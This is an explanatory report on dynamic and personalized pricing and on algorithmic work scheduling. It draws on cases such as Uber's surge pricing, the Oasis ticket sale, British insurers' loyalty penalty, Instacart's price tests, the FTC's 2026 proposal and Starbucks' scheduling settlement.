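The boycott had little visible effect on Wendy's results. Sales at its established American restaurants grew by 0.6% in the first quarter of 2024, and the company kept its share of both visits and spending among burger chains, according to Insider Monkey's *The Wendy's Company Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Profit margins at its company-run American restaurants rose by 0.6 percentage points, Wendy's (2024) reported. Much of the sales growth came from earlier price increases, and customers earning less than $75,000 were visiting less often. But the company blamed pressure on their budgets, Quartz reported, and other chains had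 the same problem.

These figures can't rule out a small or brief loss. The quarter ended on March 31, so the outcry affected only about its last five weeks, and the $1 burgers may have brought some customers back. Wendy's also never charged the higher prices that customers feared, so its sales reflect how they responded to a rumour that the company quickly denied. They might have responded differently to actually paying more for lunch.

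### Uber keeps its surges

Uber, by contrast, kept charging more at busy times. Taxi passengers were used to fares that depended on the trip, not on how many other people wanted a taxi. Uber also based its fares on time and distance, but multiplied them when riders outnumbered the available drivers. A multiplier of 1.8 raised a $10 fare to $18.

Critics called surge pricing a form of price gouging. Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore banned or capped it, and DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, replaced it with queues. Uber's riders had to accept the surge multiplier before the app sent their request to a driver, and by 2017 the app showed them the fare in dollars before they booked. David Risher, chief executive of Uber's rival Lyft, said riders hate surge pricing "with a fiery passion" (Fortune, 2024).

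But most of them seem to have kept riding. In Uber's data from Houston, the economist Juan Camilo Castillo found that riders responded very little to price in the short run. They responded more in the long run, but the elasticity was still below one, so a 10% increase in fares would reduce rides by less than 10%. This fits Okun's view that demand becomes more elastic over time, although in Houston it didn't become elastic enough to make high fares unprofitable. That may be partly because riders there had no other ride-hailing platform to switch to at the time.

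#### How a surge gets people home

Uber defended its higher prices by saying they solved a practical problem. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, a case study by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes two nights in New York. On one of them, March 21, 2015, up to four times the usual number of people nearby opened the app when an Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden. Uber raised fares for a total of 35 minutes over the next 75, to between 1.2 and 1.8 times the normal rate.

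The number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Many people who opened the app saw the higher price and waited or found another way home, so requests rose much less than app openings. The share of requests that ended in a ride did not fall, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes.

On the night of New Year's Eve, a technical fault switched off Uber's surge pricing across New York City from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m., and fares near Madison Square Garden dropped from 2.7 times the normal rate to the normal rate. Requests rose, the first riders took the available cars, and most of the others got no ride. Expected waits reached 8 minutes, according to the summary Hall and colleagues published on Uber's website.

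Two of the three researchers worked for Uber. The researchers acknowledge that drivers may have gone to the concert because they expected a crowd, whatever the price. The outage could have helped to show whether price mattered, but the same fault stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were on the road. The two nights are therefore better evidence that surge prices ration rides than that they bring out more drivers. Castillo's Houston data provide some evidence of how drivers respond, because drivers there were more likely to move towards areas with high surge prices.

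#### What riders gain

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, compares surge pricing with a single price level at all times and estimates the effects as shares of gross revenue. Riders gain 3.57%, which would be about 43 cents on a $12 ride. Drivers lose 0.98%, Uber's current profit falls by 0.50%, and the total gain is 2.15%. Riders at every income level benefit.

Castillo's 2020 draft details the method, which uses data on about half a million trips in central Houston in March and April 2017. Uber's algorithm rounded the multiplier, so riders in nearly identical conditions could see different prices. If it rounded to the nearest tenth, for example, 1.24 would become 1.2 and 1.26 would become 1.3. Castillo compared such riders to measure how price alone affected their decisions. He measured longer-run responses from experiments that changed fares and drivers' earnings, and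 estimated the value of riders' time from how they reacted to longer waits. He then combined these estimates in a model of the city and simulated what would happen without surges.

Castillo's draft attributes the pattern of gains and losses to three effects. Surges save time for riders and drivers, but riders value the time more, since they are often on their way to a flight or an appointment. Surges also give scarce rides to those willing to pay the most for them, whereas under a single price the rides go to whoever is near a car. Finally, surges let Uber charge less on average, because with a single price it would have to keep fares fairly high all day to avoid running out of cars at busy times.

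The third effect depends on what Uber would do without surges. In the draft, Castillo assumes that Uber would choose the single price level that is best for riders, which is higher than the average price under surge pricing. A city that banned surges and also froze the normal fare would instead have cheaper rides and more people left waiting. The estimate also comes from a city with only one platform, and it leaves out any resentment that doesn't change what riders do.

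In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues estimated that Uber's standard service was worth about $2.9 billion more to riders in four American cities in 2015 than they paid for it. They used almost 50 million observations and the same kind of comparison around rounded prices. This larger figure sometimes comes up in this debate, but it is the value of having the service at all, and surge pricing accounts for only part of it.

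Drivers can also cause a surge without a real shortage by going offline together until the price rises. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) looks for signs of this in the timing of prices. A long-lasting surge fee probably reflects a real shortage, while repeated short spikes suggest an artificial one. Locations in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had many fast spikes, similar to the pattern at an airport in Washington, D.C. Price patterns can't prove what drivers were doing, but riders gain nothing from paying more to end a shortage that the pricing system encouraged.

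Surge pricing also seems to reduce Uber's profit in the short run. Castillo suggests that the company accepts the loss because satisfied riders come back. If so, Uber broke the understanding that fares stay the same partly so that passengers could still rely on getting a car. Okun's steel mills could keep prices steady and still supply their loyal buyers because they knew who those buyers were, but Uber can't reserve a driver for everyone who might leave a concert.

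### Tickets for Oasis and the World Cup

Unlike higher ride fares, which can put more cars on the road, higher ticket prices can't add seats to a full stadium. When tickets for the British band Oasis's reunion tour went on sale in August 2024, fans expected to pay the advertised price. Many waited in an online queue for hours and then found that the remaining standing tickets cost more than twice as much, which they blamed on dynamic pricing.

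The Competition and Markets Authority, the British consumer regulator, investigated the seller, Ticketmaster, and found no evidence that an algorithm had adjusted prices in real time. Ticketmaster had sold standing tickets at two fixed prices, releasing the more expensive ones after the cheaper ones sold out, without explaining this to people in the queue. It also sold some seats as "platinum" at a much higher price, although they offered no more than ordinary seats nearby. In September 2025 Ticketmaster agreed to tell fans a day in advance when a sale would use tiered prices and to give people in the queue more price information.

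The regulator's remedy therefore addressed notice to buyers, and Ticketmaster may still charge two prices. The British and Irish concerts sold out, but Oasis still said it would not use dynamic pricing for its North American concerts.

At earlier football World Cups, fans could expect a ticket in a given category for a given match to keep its price. For the 2026 tournament, FIFA, which runs the World Cup, said that prices would move with demand. When FIFA released prices for supporters of the competing teams in December 2025, European fan groups called them a betrayal. Within days, FIFA added a small number of much cheaper tickets reserved for those supporters at every match, but it kept variable pricing for other tickets.

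In the ticket draw that closed in January 2026, FIFA reported many times more requests than seats. Not every request would have led to a purchase, but FIFA probably had little reason to fear losing any one fan. A supporter whose team has qualified has no competing World Cup to attend instead, and may not get another chance for years. Angry fans therefore have to put pressure on FIFA through publicity or regulators.

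### Digital price tags in the supermarket

Supermarkets depend far more on regular customers. They are now replacing paper price tags with electronic shelf labels, small screens that let a store change its prices from a central computer. Walmart says that updating the price labels on the 120,000 items in a typical store used to take two days and now takes a few minutes. Many shoppers fear that stores will charge more for ice cream on hot days, much as Ivester had proposed for Coke, and more for umbrellas in the rain.

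The best evidence against the fear that electronic shelf labels would bring surge pricing to supermarkets comes from Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray. They studied prices at an unnamed American grocery chain from 2019 to 2024. UC San Diego Rady School of Management's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) describes more than 180 million observations from 114 stores in four states. The stores installed the labels at different times between October 2022 and mid-2024, and the researchers looked for brief, unexplained price increases before and after installation.

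They found "virtually no surge pricing". Newsday reported that temporary price increases affected 0.005% of products on any given day before the labels arrived, and that the share rose by only 0.0006 percentage points afterwards. In a store with 100,000 products, that would mean going from 5 products a day to 5.6. Discounts became slightly more common. When prices changed, they generally changed across the whole chain, so individual stores were not responding to local weather or crowds.

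This is strong evidence about what one chain did in its first two years with the labels. It is weaker evidence about other chains or later years, and a search for brief spikes would miss a slow increase that never reversed. The study also doesn't test why the chain held back. Stamatopoulos argues that grocers earn thin margins on each item and need shoppers to come back every week, so angering them would hurt the business. This is Okun's theory applied to groceries. If so, the same incentive would continue to protect shoppers as technology improves.

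But in McCombs School of Business' *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos gives another reason: measuring how customers respond to a price change is notoriously difficult, so a store would struggle to adjust prices to passing events. Better software could remove that obstacle.

#### Walmart's promise

In September 2026, Walmart made its side of the understanding explicit. About 2,300 of its American stores already had digital labels, and the rest were due to get them within a year. Its chief executive, John Furner, wrote that the company doesn't set prices by the time of day and won't start. A hot afternoon or a sudden rush for an item is "never a reason to charge you more", according to Fortune's *Walmart CEO says that the retail giant and its AI shopping assistant* (2026). Furner added that prices may still rise when an item costs more to buy or transport, which is very close to Okun's rule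 that price follows cost. He also promised not to set prices by who the customer is, which the next section covers.

The detailed version, in Walmart's *Low prices. Quality goods. Always*, is less strict. The company says it does not use the labels or AI to raise prices automatically "simply because" of the weather, an event or short-term demand. But the same page lists competition, inventory and the season as factors that can affect prices, and all three can change with demand. So Walmart has clearly ruled out automatically raising umbrella prices because of a rainstorm, but not charging more for umbrellas throughout a rainy season.

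Critics also pointed to a Walmart patent that they said could allow dynamic pricing (James, 2026, *Walmart CEO addresses dynamic pricing concerns*). A patent lets a company stop others from using an invention but doesn't oblige the company to use it. Furner's letter does make it riskier for Walmart to break its promise, much as the five-cent signs once did for Coca-Cola, because any customer can now quote it back to the company.

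#### What the objectors want

Consumer advocates argue that stores could eventually use digital price tags for surge pricing or individual prices, even if they do not now. Labour unions also oppose them, according to ABC News' *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026), and one Arizona lawmaker who proposed a ban expects the tags to eliminate jobs. A poll for the food workers' union found that 67% of Americans favoured banning digital price tags in grocery stores, according to Gadget Review's *Majority Of Americans Want Surveillance Pricing Banned*. The union has an interest in the result because its members change the paper tags, but two-thirds is a large share given that digital tags have so far had little effect on prices.

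The study of the grocery chain counters the claim that digital labels have already led to surges, but it can't resolve the objection that they remove a safeguard. When a price change takes two days of work, a store can't profit from an hour of high demand, even if its managers want to. With digital labels, shoppers have to rely on the store choosing not to raise prices at those times.

A ban would also prevent useful price cuts, though. The Dutch and Belgian supermarket chain Albert Heijn has tested a system that marks down food close to its expiry date every 15 minutes, and says the system prevents more than 250 tons of food waste a year. A rule that allowed rapid price cuts but limited rapid increases would keep most of that benefit and address the main complaint.

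### Why people accept moving prices for flights but not for milk

In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), retail analyst Neil Saunders gave one explanation for why customers see demand-based prices differently for groceries than for flights and roads. Space on planes and roads is limited, so customers see a reason for the price to rise. Groceries are plentiful, so a higher price for milk at six in the evening looks like the shop taking advantage of people on their way home from work.

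Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, however. Oasis tickets were very scarce, yet fans objected to paying more for them. People may tolerate higher prices more readily when those prices ease the shortage, as surge pricing does by bringing in more drivers. But higher fares can't add seats to tonight's flight, and travellers mostly tolerate them.

Habit probably matters more. Airline passengers have known for decades that fares change, so many no longer treat one fixed price as the reference transaction, while concertgoers still compare the price with the one on the poster. If Kahneman and colleagues are right that people come to accept whatever is normal, shoppers could get used to moving prices for groceries too. But habit doesn't always bring approval. Risher said that riders hated surge pricing about a decade after Uber had made it familiar.

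Advance notice makes a price easier to accept because it leaves people a choice. A traveller who sees a high fare a month ahead can pick another day, and an Uber rider can turn down a surge fare and take a bus. The Oasis fans learned the price only after hours in a queue, with minutes to decide. Shoppers who find that milk has gone up since yesterday are in a similar position because they have already made the trip to the store.

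People also need food every week and can't put off buying it for long. Someone who works fixed hours may be able to shop only when the store is busy, and would regularly pay more if prices followed demand. A passenger can compare two fares in a minute, but a weekly shop involves dozens of prices, and Saunders doubts that supermarket shoppers can remember all the prices on the shelves. They don't have to keep checking if prices are steady.

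## What happened when prices were fitted to the individual customer?

When a price changes with demand, two people buying at the same moment still pay the same amount. Personalized prices, coupons and renewal offers remove that safeguard and can be hidden from other customers. A regulator with access to British insurers' records documented that they personalized renewal prices for millions of customers. The American evidence is weaker. Shoppers found Amazon and Instacart showing people different prices, and Delta's president spoke of tailoring fares to the individual, but all three companies denied using personal data to set prices.

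### From data to a price

A personalized price usually starts with records of what someone has bought, viewed or clicked on. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, published early findings about companies that supply pricing tools. The tools could use a shopper's location, demographics, browsing, past purchases, mouse movements and items left in an online cart, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026). A model uses such data to predict, typically, the most a person would pay or how likely they are to go elsewhere. The firm then picks the price that should earn it the most from that person.

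Suppose an insurer charges £400 for a policy that costs it £350 to provide, and 10% of customers leave at renewal, so it expects to earn 0.9 × £50, or £45, from each. Raising the price to £440 increases the margin to £90. A customer who compares quotes every year might then have a 60% chance of leaving, which cuts the expected profit to £36. One who seldom checks might have only a 15% chance of leaving, which raises it to £76.50. The insurer therefore charges the extra £40 only to the second customer, although both cost the same to insure. It uses a model to predict which customers are unlikely to leave, whereas the landlord happened to find out that the tenant was unlikely to move.

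Coupons can also fit prices to individual customers. A shop that wants to charge captive customers $12 and everyone else $10 can raise the listed price to $12 and email a $2 coupon to those who seem likely to leave. In the Canadian surveys, people resented a lost discount much less than a surcharge, and a customer who never receives the coupon may not know that it exists.

### Amazon's DVD prices

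In September 2000, members of an online forum for DVD collectors found that Amazon was quoting them different prices for the same films. One man had bought *Titus* for $24.49 and saw it a week later at $26.24. He deleted the cookies that let the site recognize his computer, and the price fell to $22.74. It seemed to many customers that Amazon was charging returning buyers more than new ones.

Amazon said it had varied its discounts at random to see how sales responded and had not used any information about customers. It refunded 6,896 people an average of $3.10 each, about $21,000 in total. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said even a random test had been a mistake because it made customers uncertain. He also said the company had never tested prices based on demographics and never would.

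No evidence emerged that Amazon had targeted regular customers, so the price differences were probably not personalized. But customers' anger suggests that they already considered a single price for everyone part of the deal, although Amazon had never promised one. They discovered the differences only because collectors talked to one another and a few knew how to delete cookies.

### The loyalty penalty in British insurance

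British home and motor insurers attracted new customers with low first-year prices, then raised the price at each renewal for people who were unlikely to switch. The practice became known as price walking, and the extra cost to customers became known as the loyalty penalty. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, found that firms used complex pricing techniques to identify customers who would renew at a higher price. It estimated that six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion that year, about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk.

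Okun thought that loyal customers stop shopping around because they trust the seller to keep its terms steady. The insurers benefited from that habit while making the terms worse. They could see what happened at renewal each year, so this looks like a profitable breach of the implicit contract.

Competition did little to prevent high renewal prices, because insurers competed mainly for new customers. If one insurer gave up high renewal prices, it would have struggled to match its rivals' introductory offers, and shoppers on price comparison websites would have gone to those rivals. It could therefore have lost business even if most people preferred its way of pricing.

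Since January 2022, FCA rules have required insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would pay through the same sales channel. Insurers may still charge more to someone who has become riskier to insure. The FCA forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years, but it expected introductory discounts to shrink, so people who switched every year could pay more.

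Its later evaluation found that the gap between new and renewing customers had narrowed. Total premiums are a poor measure of the ban's effect because repair costs pushed up motor premiums for everyone soon after it began. The ban addresses the breach more directly than a rule about data would, since it applies however an insurer worked out that someone would stay.

### Instacart's price tests and Delta's fares

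In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the policy group Groundwork Collaborative published a study of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. They asked 437 volunteers in four cities to look up the same groceries from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at as many as five. The highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest, and the gap averaged 13%. At one Safeway in Washington, a carton of eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79.

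The total price of identical baskets differed by about 7%. The study suggested that this could add up to a difference of around $1,200 a year for a family of four. But a family would pay that much more only if it kept getting the higher prices. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, much of the difference would even out.

Instacart said the assignment was random. It said a small number of retailers were running short tests with its Eversight software, and that the tests did not use personal data. The study showed that shoppers saw different prices but could not determine why. Later that month, Instacart stopped retailers from running such tests on its platform. Like Amazon, it gave up a practice it said was not personalized, presumably because customers objected to the price differences regardless of how they were assigned.

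Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors in July 2025 that software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company, was helping to set about 3% of the airline's domestic fares, and that Delta aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. He had previously spoken of a price available to "you, the individual". Three senators then asked Delta whether it planned to charge each passenger the most that passenger would pay.

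Delta replied that it had never set individual prices based on personal data, was not testing them and did not plan to use them. It said Fetcherr's software worked with aggregated data. If so, Delta was using AI for ordinary dynamic pricing. Outsiders had no good way to check, because passengers can also see different fares if they search a minute apart or if different seats are left.

### How common is it?

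The January 2025 FTC findings are the most-quoted evidence that personalized pricing is common. The companies FTC staff examined had at least 250 clients. Genn, DiResta and Williford (2026) say in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* that the study confirmed the practice is widespread. But that figure counts businesses that bought a service, and it doesn't show how many of them charged individuals different prices. Morgan Lewis reports that two FTC commissioners objected at the time that the findings were premature. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency. In August 2026, the agency wrote in the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood".

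Retail analyst Neil Saunders told Marketplace that personalized pricing is not very widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common, because AI makes it easier and online shoppers can't see one another's screens.

Individual examples are suggestive but hard to interpret. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a reporter who changed his browser's location and found that shoppers in San Francisco saw higher prices for the same New York hotel rooms than shoppers in Phoenix. This is pricing by place, which is cruder than pricing by person. The New York City Council has cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, since they might not get home otherwise. If true, this is a clear case of exploiting people who are stuck, but it rests on one person's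 account.

Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors over app prices that depended on whether a customer was inside the store. Reports differ on where the prices were lower. Smalley reports that prosecutors accused Target of showing lower prices to people in the car park. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes a television that cost $499 in the store and $599 in the car park.

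Some firms do fit prices to individual customers, and the technology for it is on sale, but nobody outside the firms knows how many prices are affected. The lack of proven cases is not very reassuring, because customers can't easily detect them. In Britain, the full scale of the loyalty penalty became clear only after the regulator obtained data from insurers.

### Can personalized prices help poorer customers?

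Economists have a serious argument for letting firms charge people different amounts. A shop with one price has to balance customers who would pay a lot against those who would pay only a little. If it can tell them apart, it can lower the price for the second group without giving a discount to the first.

Suppose a product costs a shop $10 to supply. The shop has 100 poorer customers, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $20. It also has 100 richer customers, for whom the spread is even between $0 and $30. The shop knows only which group each customer belongs to.

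| | One price for all | A price for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Price for poorer customers | $17 | $15 |
| Price for richer customers | $17 | $20 |
| Poorer customers who buy | 15 | 25 |
| Richer customers who buy | 43 | 33 |
| Shop's profit | $408 | $458 |
| Customers' total gain | $304 | $229 |

A customer's gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid. With separate prices, poorer customers pay $2 less and ten more of them can buy. The shop earns $50 more, but customers as a whole lose $75, because richer customers lose more than poorer ones gain.

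Separate prices can also help some customers without making others pay more. If some of the richer customers would pay up to $40, a shop with a single price would charge $25 and sell nothing to the poorer group. With separate prices, it would still charge richer customers $25 but offer poorer ones $15, so 25 people who had gone without could buy.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices with customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They estimated that personalized prices would earn 19% more profit than the best single price. More than 60% of customers would benefit, although customers as a whole would lose. This real market had the same mixture of winners and losers as the invented shop. But ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, so we can learn little from the study about poor households.

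Rivals could change the outcome, because a firm that recognizes a competitor's customers can offer them a better deal. But the FTC cites work by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that customers can be worse off when only some firms in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can. The agency reads the limited research as showing that customers become less likely to benefit as personalization gets more sophisticated.

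The argument that personalization helps the poor also assumes that people who would pay more can afford to. Someone may accept a high price because they are rich, or because they have no car, are short of time or don't know that a cheaper offer exists. A firm can use software to predict who will leave without distinguishing between these reasons. In Britain, the FCA found that one in three people paying high insurance premiums had at least one sign of vulnerability, such as low financial capability. A student or pensioner discount is a safer way to help people with less money, because it can be based on a status that tends to go with low income and the firm can publish the terms.

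### A customer's expectation as a legal test

The FTC says that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. Its August 2026 proposal instead applies an existing law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Where customers "reasonably expect" that a price will not vary with their personal data, a firm that personalizes it would have to disclose clearly that the price is personalized, on what basis, and with what types of data.

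According to the proposal, people who see a price on a shelf or a retailer's website reasonably expect anyone else shopping there at the same time to see the same price, even if the shop never promised this. They expect it because most shops have long priced that way, and they rely on it when deciding whether to compare prices elsewhere. They are in the same position as Okun's hotel guest.

The proposal exempts prices that move with supply and demand for everyone, so it would not affect a surge fare that every rider in the area sees. It also accepts risk as a reason for insurance and credit prices to differ between people. That reason would not cover the loyalty penalty, which depended on how likely customers were to renew.

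The FTC gives two legal grounds for the duty to disclose. Silence can be deceptive when it misleads a reasonable customer about something that would affect the decision to buy. It can also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Customers who don't know that a price is personalized have no reason to try another shop or browse privately to avoid it. The FTC adds that sellers could probably provide any benefits of personalization without hiding it.

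The proposal gives seven examples of pricing that would raise concern without adequate disclosure. In one, a grocery chain charges a household more for milk because its data show that several children live there. In others, a hotel charges more to someone travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charges more to someone who doesn't have a rival's app. Most of the examples involve an urgent need or a lack of alternatives, and none involves charging a customer more simply for being rich. They are much like the cases that people in the Canadian surveys condemned forty years earlier.

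A vague notice that a price is "specially selected" would not be enough, because it could mislead customers into thinking the price is a discount. The FTC would probably accept an accurate statement that the price reflects the customer's willingness to pay, as estimated from earlier purchases through the same account. Few shops would want to display that statement, so a duty to disclose might discourage personalized pricing almost as well as a ban. But the agency declined to say whether some personalized prices are unfair even when the firm discloses them.

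This would make part of an implicit contract enforceable. A firm could still charge customers different prices, but it would have to warn them. The case would be simpler against a firm that had made a public promise. Walmart's chief executive promised in September 2026 that the company would not base prices on who the customer is, so the FTC could treat a secret breach as a false statement without showing what shoppers expect.

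Basing the duty to disclose on what shoppers expect has a weakness, though, because expectations adapt. If personalized prices spread, it will become harder to argue that shoppers reasonably expect a single price, and the duty will weaken. Disclosure could speed this up, since people who see a notice beside every price will soon stop expecting everyone to pay the same.

As of early December 2026, public records showed no final version of the proposal. The convenience-store association NACS (2026) had asked for 60 more days to comment, warning of risks to loyalty programs and discounts. The FTC (2026) allowed seven, which moved the deadline to September 25. The House Oversight Committee (2026) welcomed the proposal and asked when it would be final. A final statement would not bind anyone by itself, because the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a firm had broken an existing law.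 In October the agency also ordered nine companies to explain how they personalize prices and pay.

### State and city laws

States and cities have gone further than the FTC, and several have banned the practice outright.

| Place | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, disclosure law | Requires a notice when an algorithm sets a price using personal data | In force since 2025 |
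| Maryland | Bans personalized pricing by food retailers | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Bans the use of personal data to set prices for groceries and certain household goods | Signed July 23, 2026 |
| Seattle | Bans surveillance pricing | Signed October 2026 |
| New York City | Bans surveillance pricing in shops and online, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed November 12, 2026; unsigned on November 17 |
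| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Would ban most surveillance pricing | Passed June 10, 2026; governor undecided on November 19 |

New York's existing law requires this notice: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The wording is the same whether the data raised or lowered the price, so a shopper learns only that someone else may have a different price. Connecticut has chosen a more informative notice, which says that personal data *increased* the price, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*. The firm gives July 2027 as the starting date, while Genn and colleagues give October 2026.

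Maryland's law covers data from loyalty programs, browsing and past purchases, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). It uses the term "dynamic pricing" for the practice, while California and Illinois use "surveillance pricing" and New York uses "personalized algorithmic pricing". The law firm warns that a national retailer may struggle to comply with rules that use different terms for similar things. A Consumer Reports analyst told Smalley that firms that have to change their practices for New York City may change them everywhere.

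The city council passed its ban by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it, but Marketplace reported on November 17 that he had not yet signed it.

Businesses object mainly that such laws will end discounts. The Business Council of New York State has started a six-figure campaign against the state and city bills. It argues that the state bill's wording would stop companies from giving certain discounts to particular customers. The state attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes that reading, according to Clark (2026) in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. Bolt (2026) reports in *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* that on December 1 the council was still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill.

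Uber's delivery service lets restaurants offer discounts to people based on their searches and earlier orders. A spokesman told Kim that the city's ban would make it harder for small restaurants with little money for marketing to reach customers and compete with national chains. The city council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the law would not affect discounts. A council press release, quoted by Smalley, describes an exemption for genuine discounts and rewards that are "legitimate and transparent".

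The effect of that exemption depends largely on how officials apply it. Exempting all discounts would let a shop raise its listed price and send secret coupons to everyone except its captive customers, but banning all targeted discounts would take away offers that some people need. Reading "transparent" to mean that a shop must publish the terms of a discount seems a workable middle course, because customers could then see what others pay and what they would have to do to pay the same.

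## What happened when software began to write work schedules?

Algorithmic scheduling adjusts working hours to demand, much as dynamic pricing adjusts prices. A worker who loses a shift still owes the rent and may already have paid for childcare, while a customer who meets an unexpected price can often wait or shop elsewhere. Algorithmic scheduling has caused public anger and led to new laws. Researchers have also been able to test it more directly than most pricing software, because the clothing chain Gap let them change the schedules in some of its shops and measure the effect on sales.

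### Three days' notice at Starbucks

In August 2014 *The New York Times* profiled Jannette Navarro, a single mother who earned $9 an hour as a barista at Starbucks. The company used software from Kronos to work out which of its 130,000 baristas it needed, where and when. Navarro rarely knew her shifts more than three days before the week began, so she often had to find childcare for her son at short notice. On one weekend that July, according to Mother Jones' *How Software Turns Low-Wage Work Into Constant Chaos* (2014), she worked until 11 p.m. on Friday, then started at 4 a.m. on Saturday and 5 a.m. on Sunday. Retail workers call a closing shift followed by an opening shift a "clopening".

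Starbucks responded the next day, saying it would revise the software to give managers more say, post all hours at least a week ahead, stop requiring clopenings, and try to move workers with long commutes to nearer stores. HuffPost pointed out that these policies might be hard to enforce, since store managers had to carry them out. A Starbucks spokesman did not say whether a manager who ignored them would face any penalty.

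A year later, *The Grind* (Sen and Gleason, 2015) reported that workers across the country said little had changed. The report came from an advocacy group that campaigns for scheduling laws, so it is weak evidence by itself. New York City later gathered stronger evidence from hundreds of employees and from Starbucks' own data. In *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025), the city said the company had broken the city's scheduling law more than 500,000 times since 2021, at over 300 locations. Most baristas never got a regular schedule, and Starbucks routinely cut people's hours by more than 15%. The company agreed to pay $38.9 million, most of it to more than 15,000 workers, who would get $50 for each week they worked during a three-year period.

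The city did not blame the software. Store managers or head office could have caused many of the violations.

### From a sales forecast to a shift

Scheduling software starts with a forecast. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) explain in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* that a retailer usually takes a store's sales or customer traffic from the same week of the previous year and adjusts the figure for trends and weather. The software then converts the forecast into hours of labour. Gap, for example, records sales and traffic every 15 minutes, which is detailed enough to match staff to demand within the hour. Suppose a café expects 24 customers between 8:00 and 8:15 and nine between 10:00 and 10:15, and each barista can serve six customers in 15 minutes. The café needs four baristas for the first period and two for the second.

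The program then assigns the hours to workers, who have told the employer when they are available. It fills the full-time workers' hours first and divides the rest among the part-timers, who therefore absorb most of any change. If a store cuts its weekly total by 10%, from 400 hours to 360, and full-time staff keep their 200, the part-timers' hours fall by 20%, from 200 to 160.

Part-timers usually offer more hours than they get, so there are many ways to divide the remaining hours among them. One person's hours can change sharply from week to week even if the total barely changes. Carrie Gleason, who co-wrote the Starbucks survey, showed Oregon legislators this pattern in a year of individual schedules from one retail store. She called it "hidden stability" because workers had erratic hours although the store's needs were much steadier.

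The schedule can still change after the store posts it. The software tracks sales and customer traffic as they happen, and managers can add, shorten or cancel shifts in response. Some stores also use on-call shifts. The worker has to keep the time free, learns only a few hours beforehand whether the store needs her, and generally earns nothing if it doesn't.

### Hours in return for availability

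Few of these workers have a written guarantee of their hours. The usual understanding is that the employer provides fairly steady hours and reasonable notice, and the worker stays available and makes an effort. This arrangement is a modest version of Okun's career job and includes some wage insurance. A store stops providing that insurance when it cancels shifts because sales are slow.

Gap and its workers had both partly withdrawn from this exchange. About half of the part-time staff wanted more hours, and 49% had a second job. They couldn't count on Gap for extra shifts, so they made other commitments and then had to turn down shifts Gap offered. Managers concluded that they needed to hire more people, which left fewer hours for each worker. Effort suffered too, and one store manager told Williams and colleagues that people with erratic schedules do "just enough to not get fired".

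### How common are unpredictable schedules?

The best-known evidence comes from the Shift Project, a series of surveys led by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett. They recruit workers at large American retail and restaurant chains through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that name the employer. *Losing sleep over work scheduling* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) used answers from about 16,000 hourly workers at 144 companies in 2018 and 2019. About 60% usually had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. In the previous month or so, 67% had a shift's timing or length changed, 45% had worked a "clopening" (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning), and 26% had been on call.

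Workers with these schedules reported worse sleep. On a four-point scale, people whose shifts had changed at short notice rated their sleep 0.19 points lower than otherwise similar workers, the same difference as for having a child under five. On-call workers rated their sleep 0.12 points lower, a slightly larger difference than for regular night shifts.

Distress follows a similar pattern. Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers' schedules* reports that, in an early survey by Schneider and Harknett, workers whose employer had cancelled a shift were more likely to be distressed. But even workers with no cancelled shift had a 45% chance of distress, so scheduling is far from the only thing wrong with these jobs. *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health* (Harknett and Schneider, 2020) also links parents' unpredictable schedules to behavioural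 problems in young children.

Saravanan Kesavan and Camelia Kuhnen studied a department store chain and found that unstable schedules increased turnover even among highly productive employees. They estimated that turnover might cost the chain as much as 20% of its payroll.

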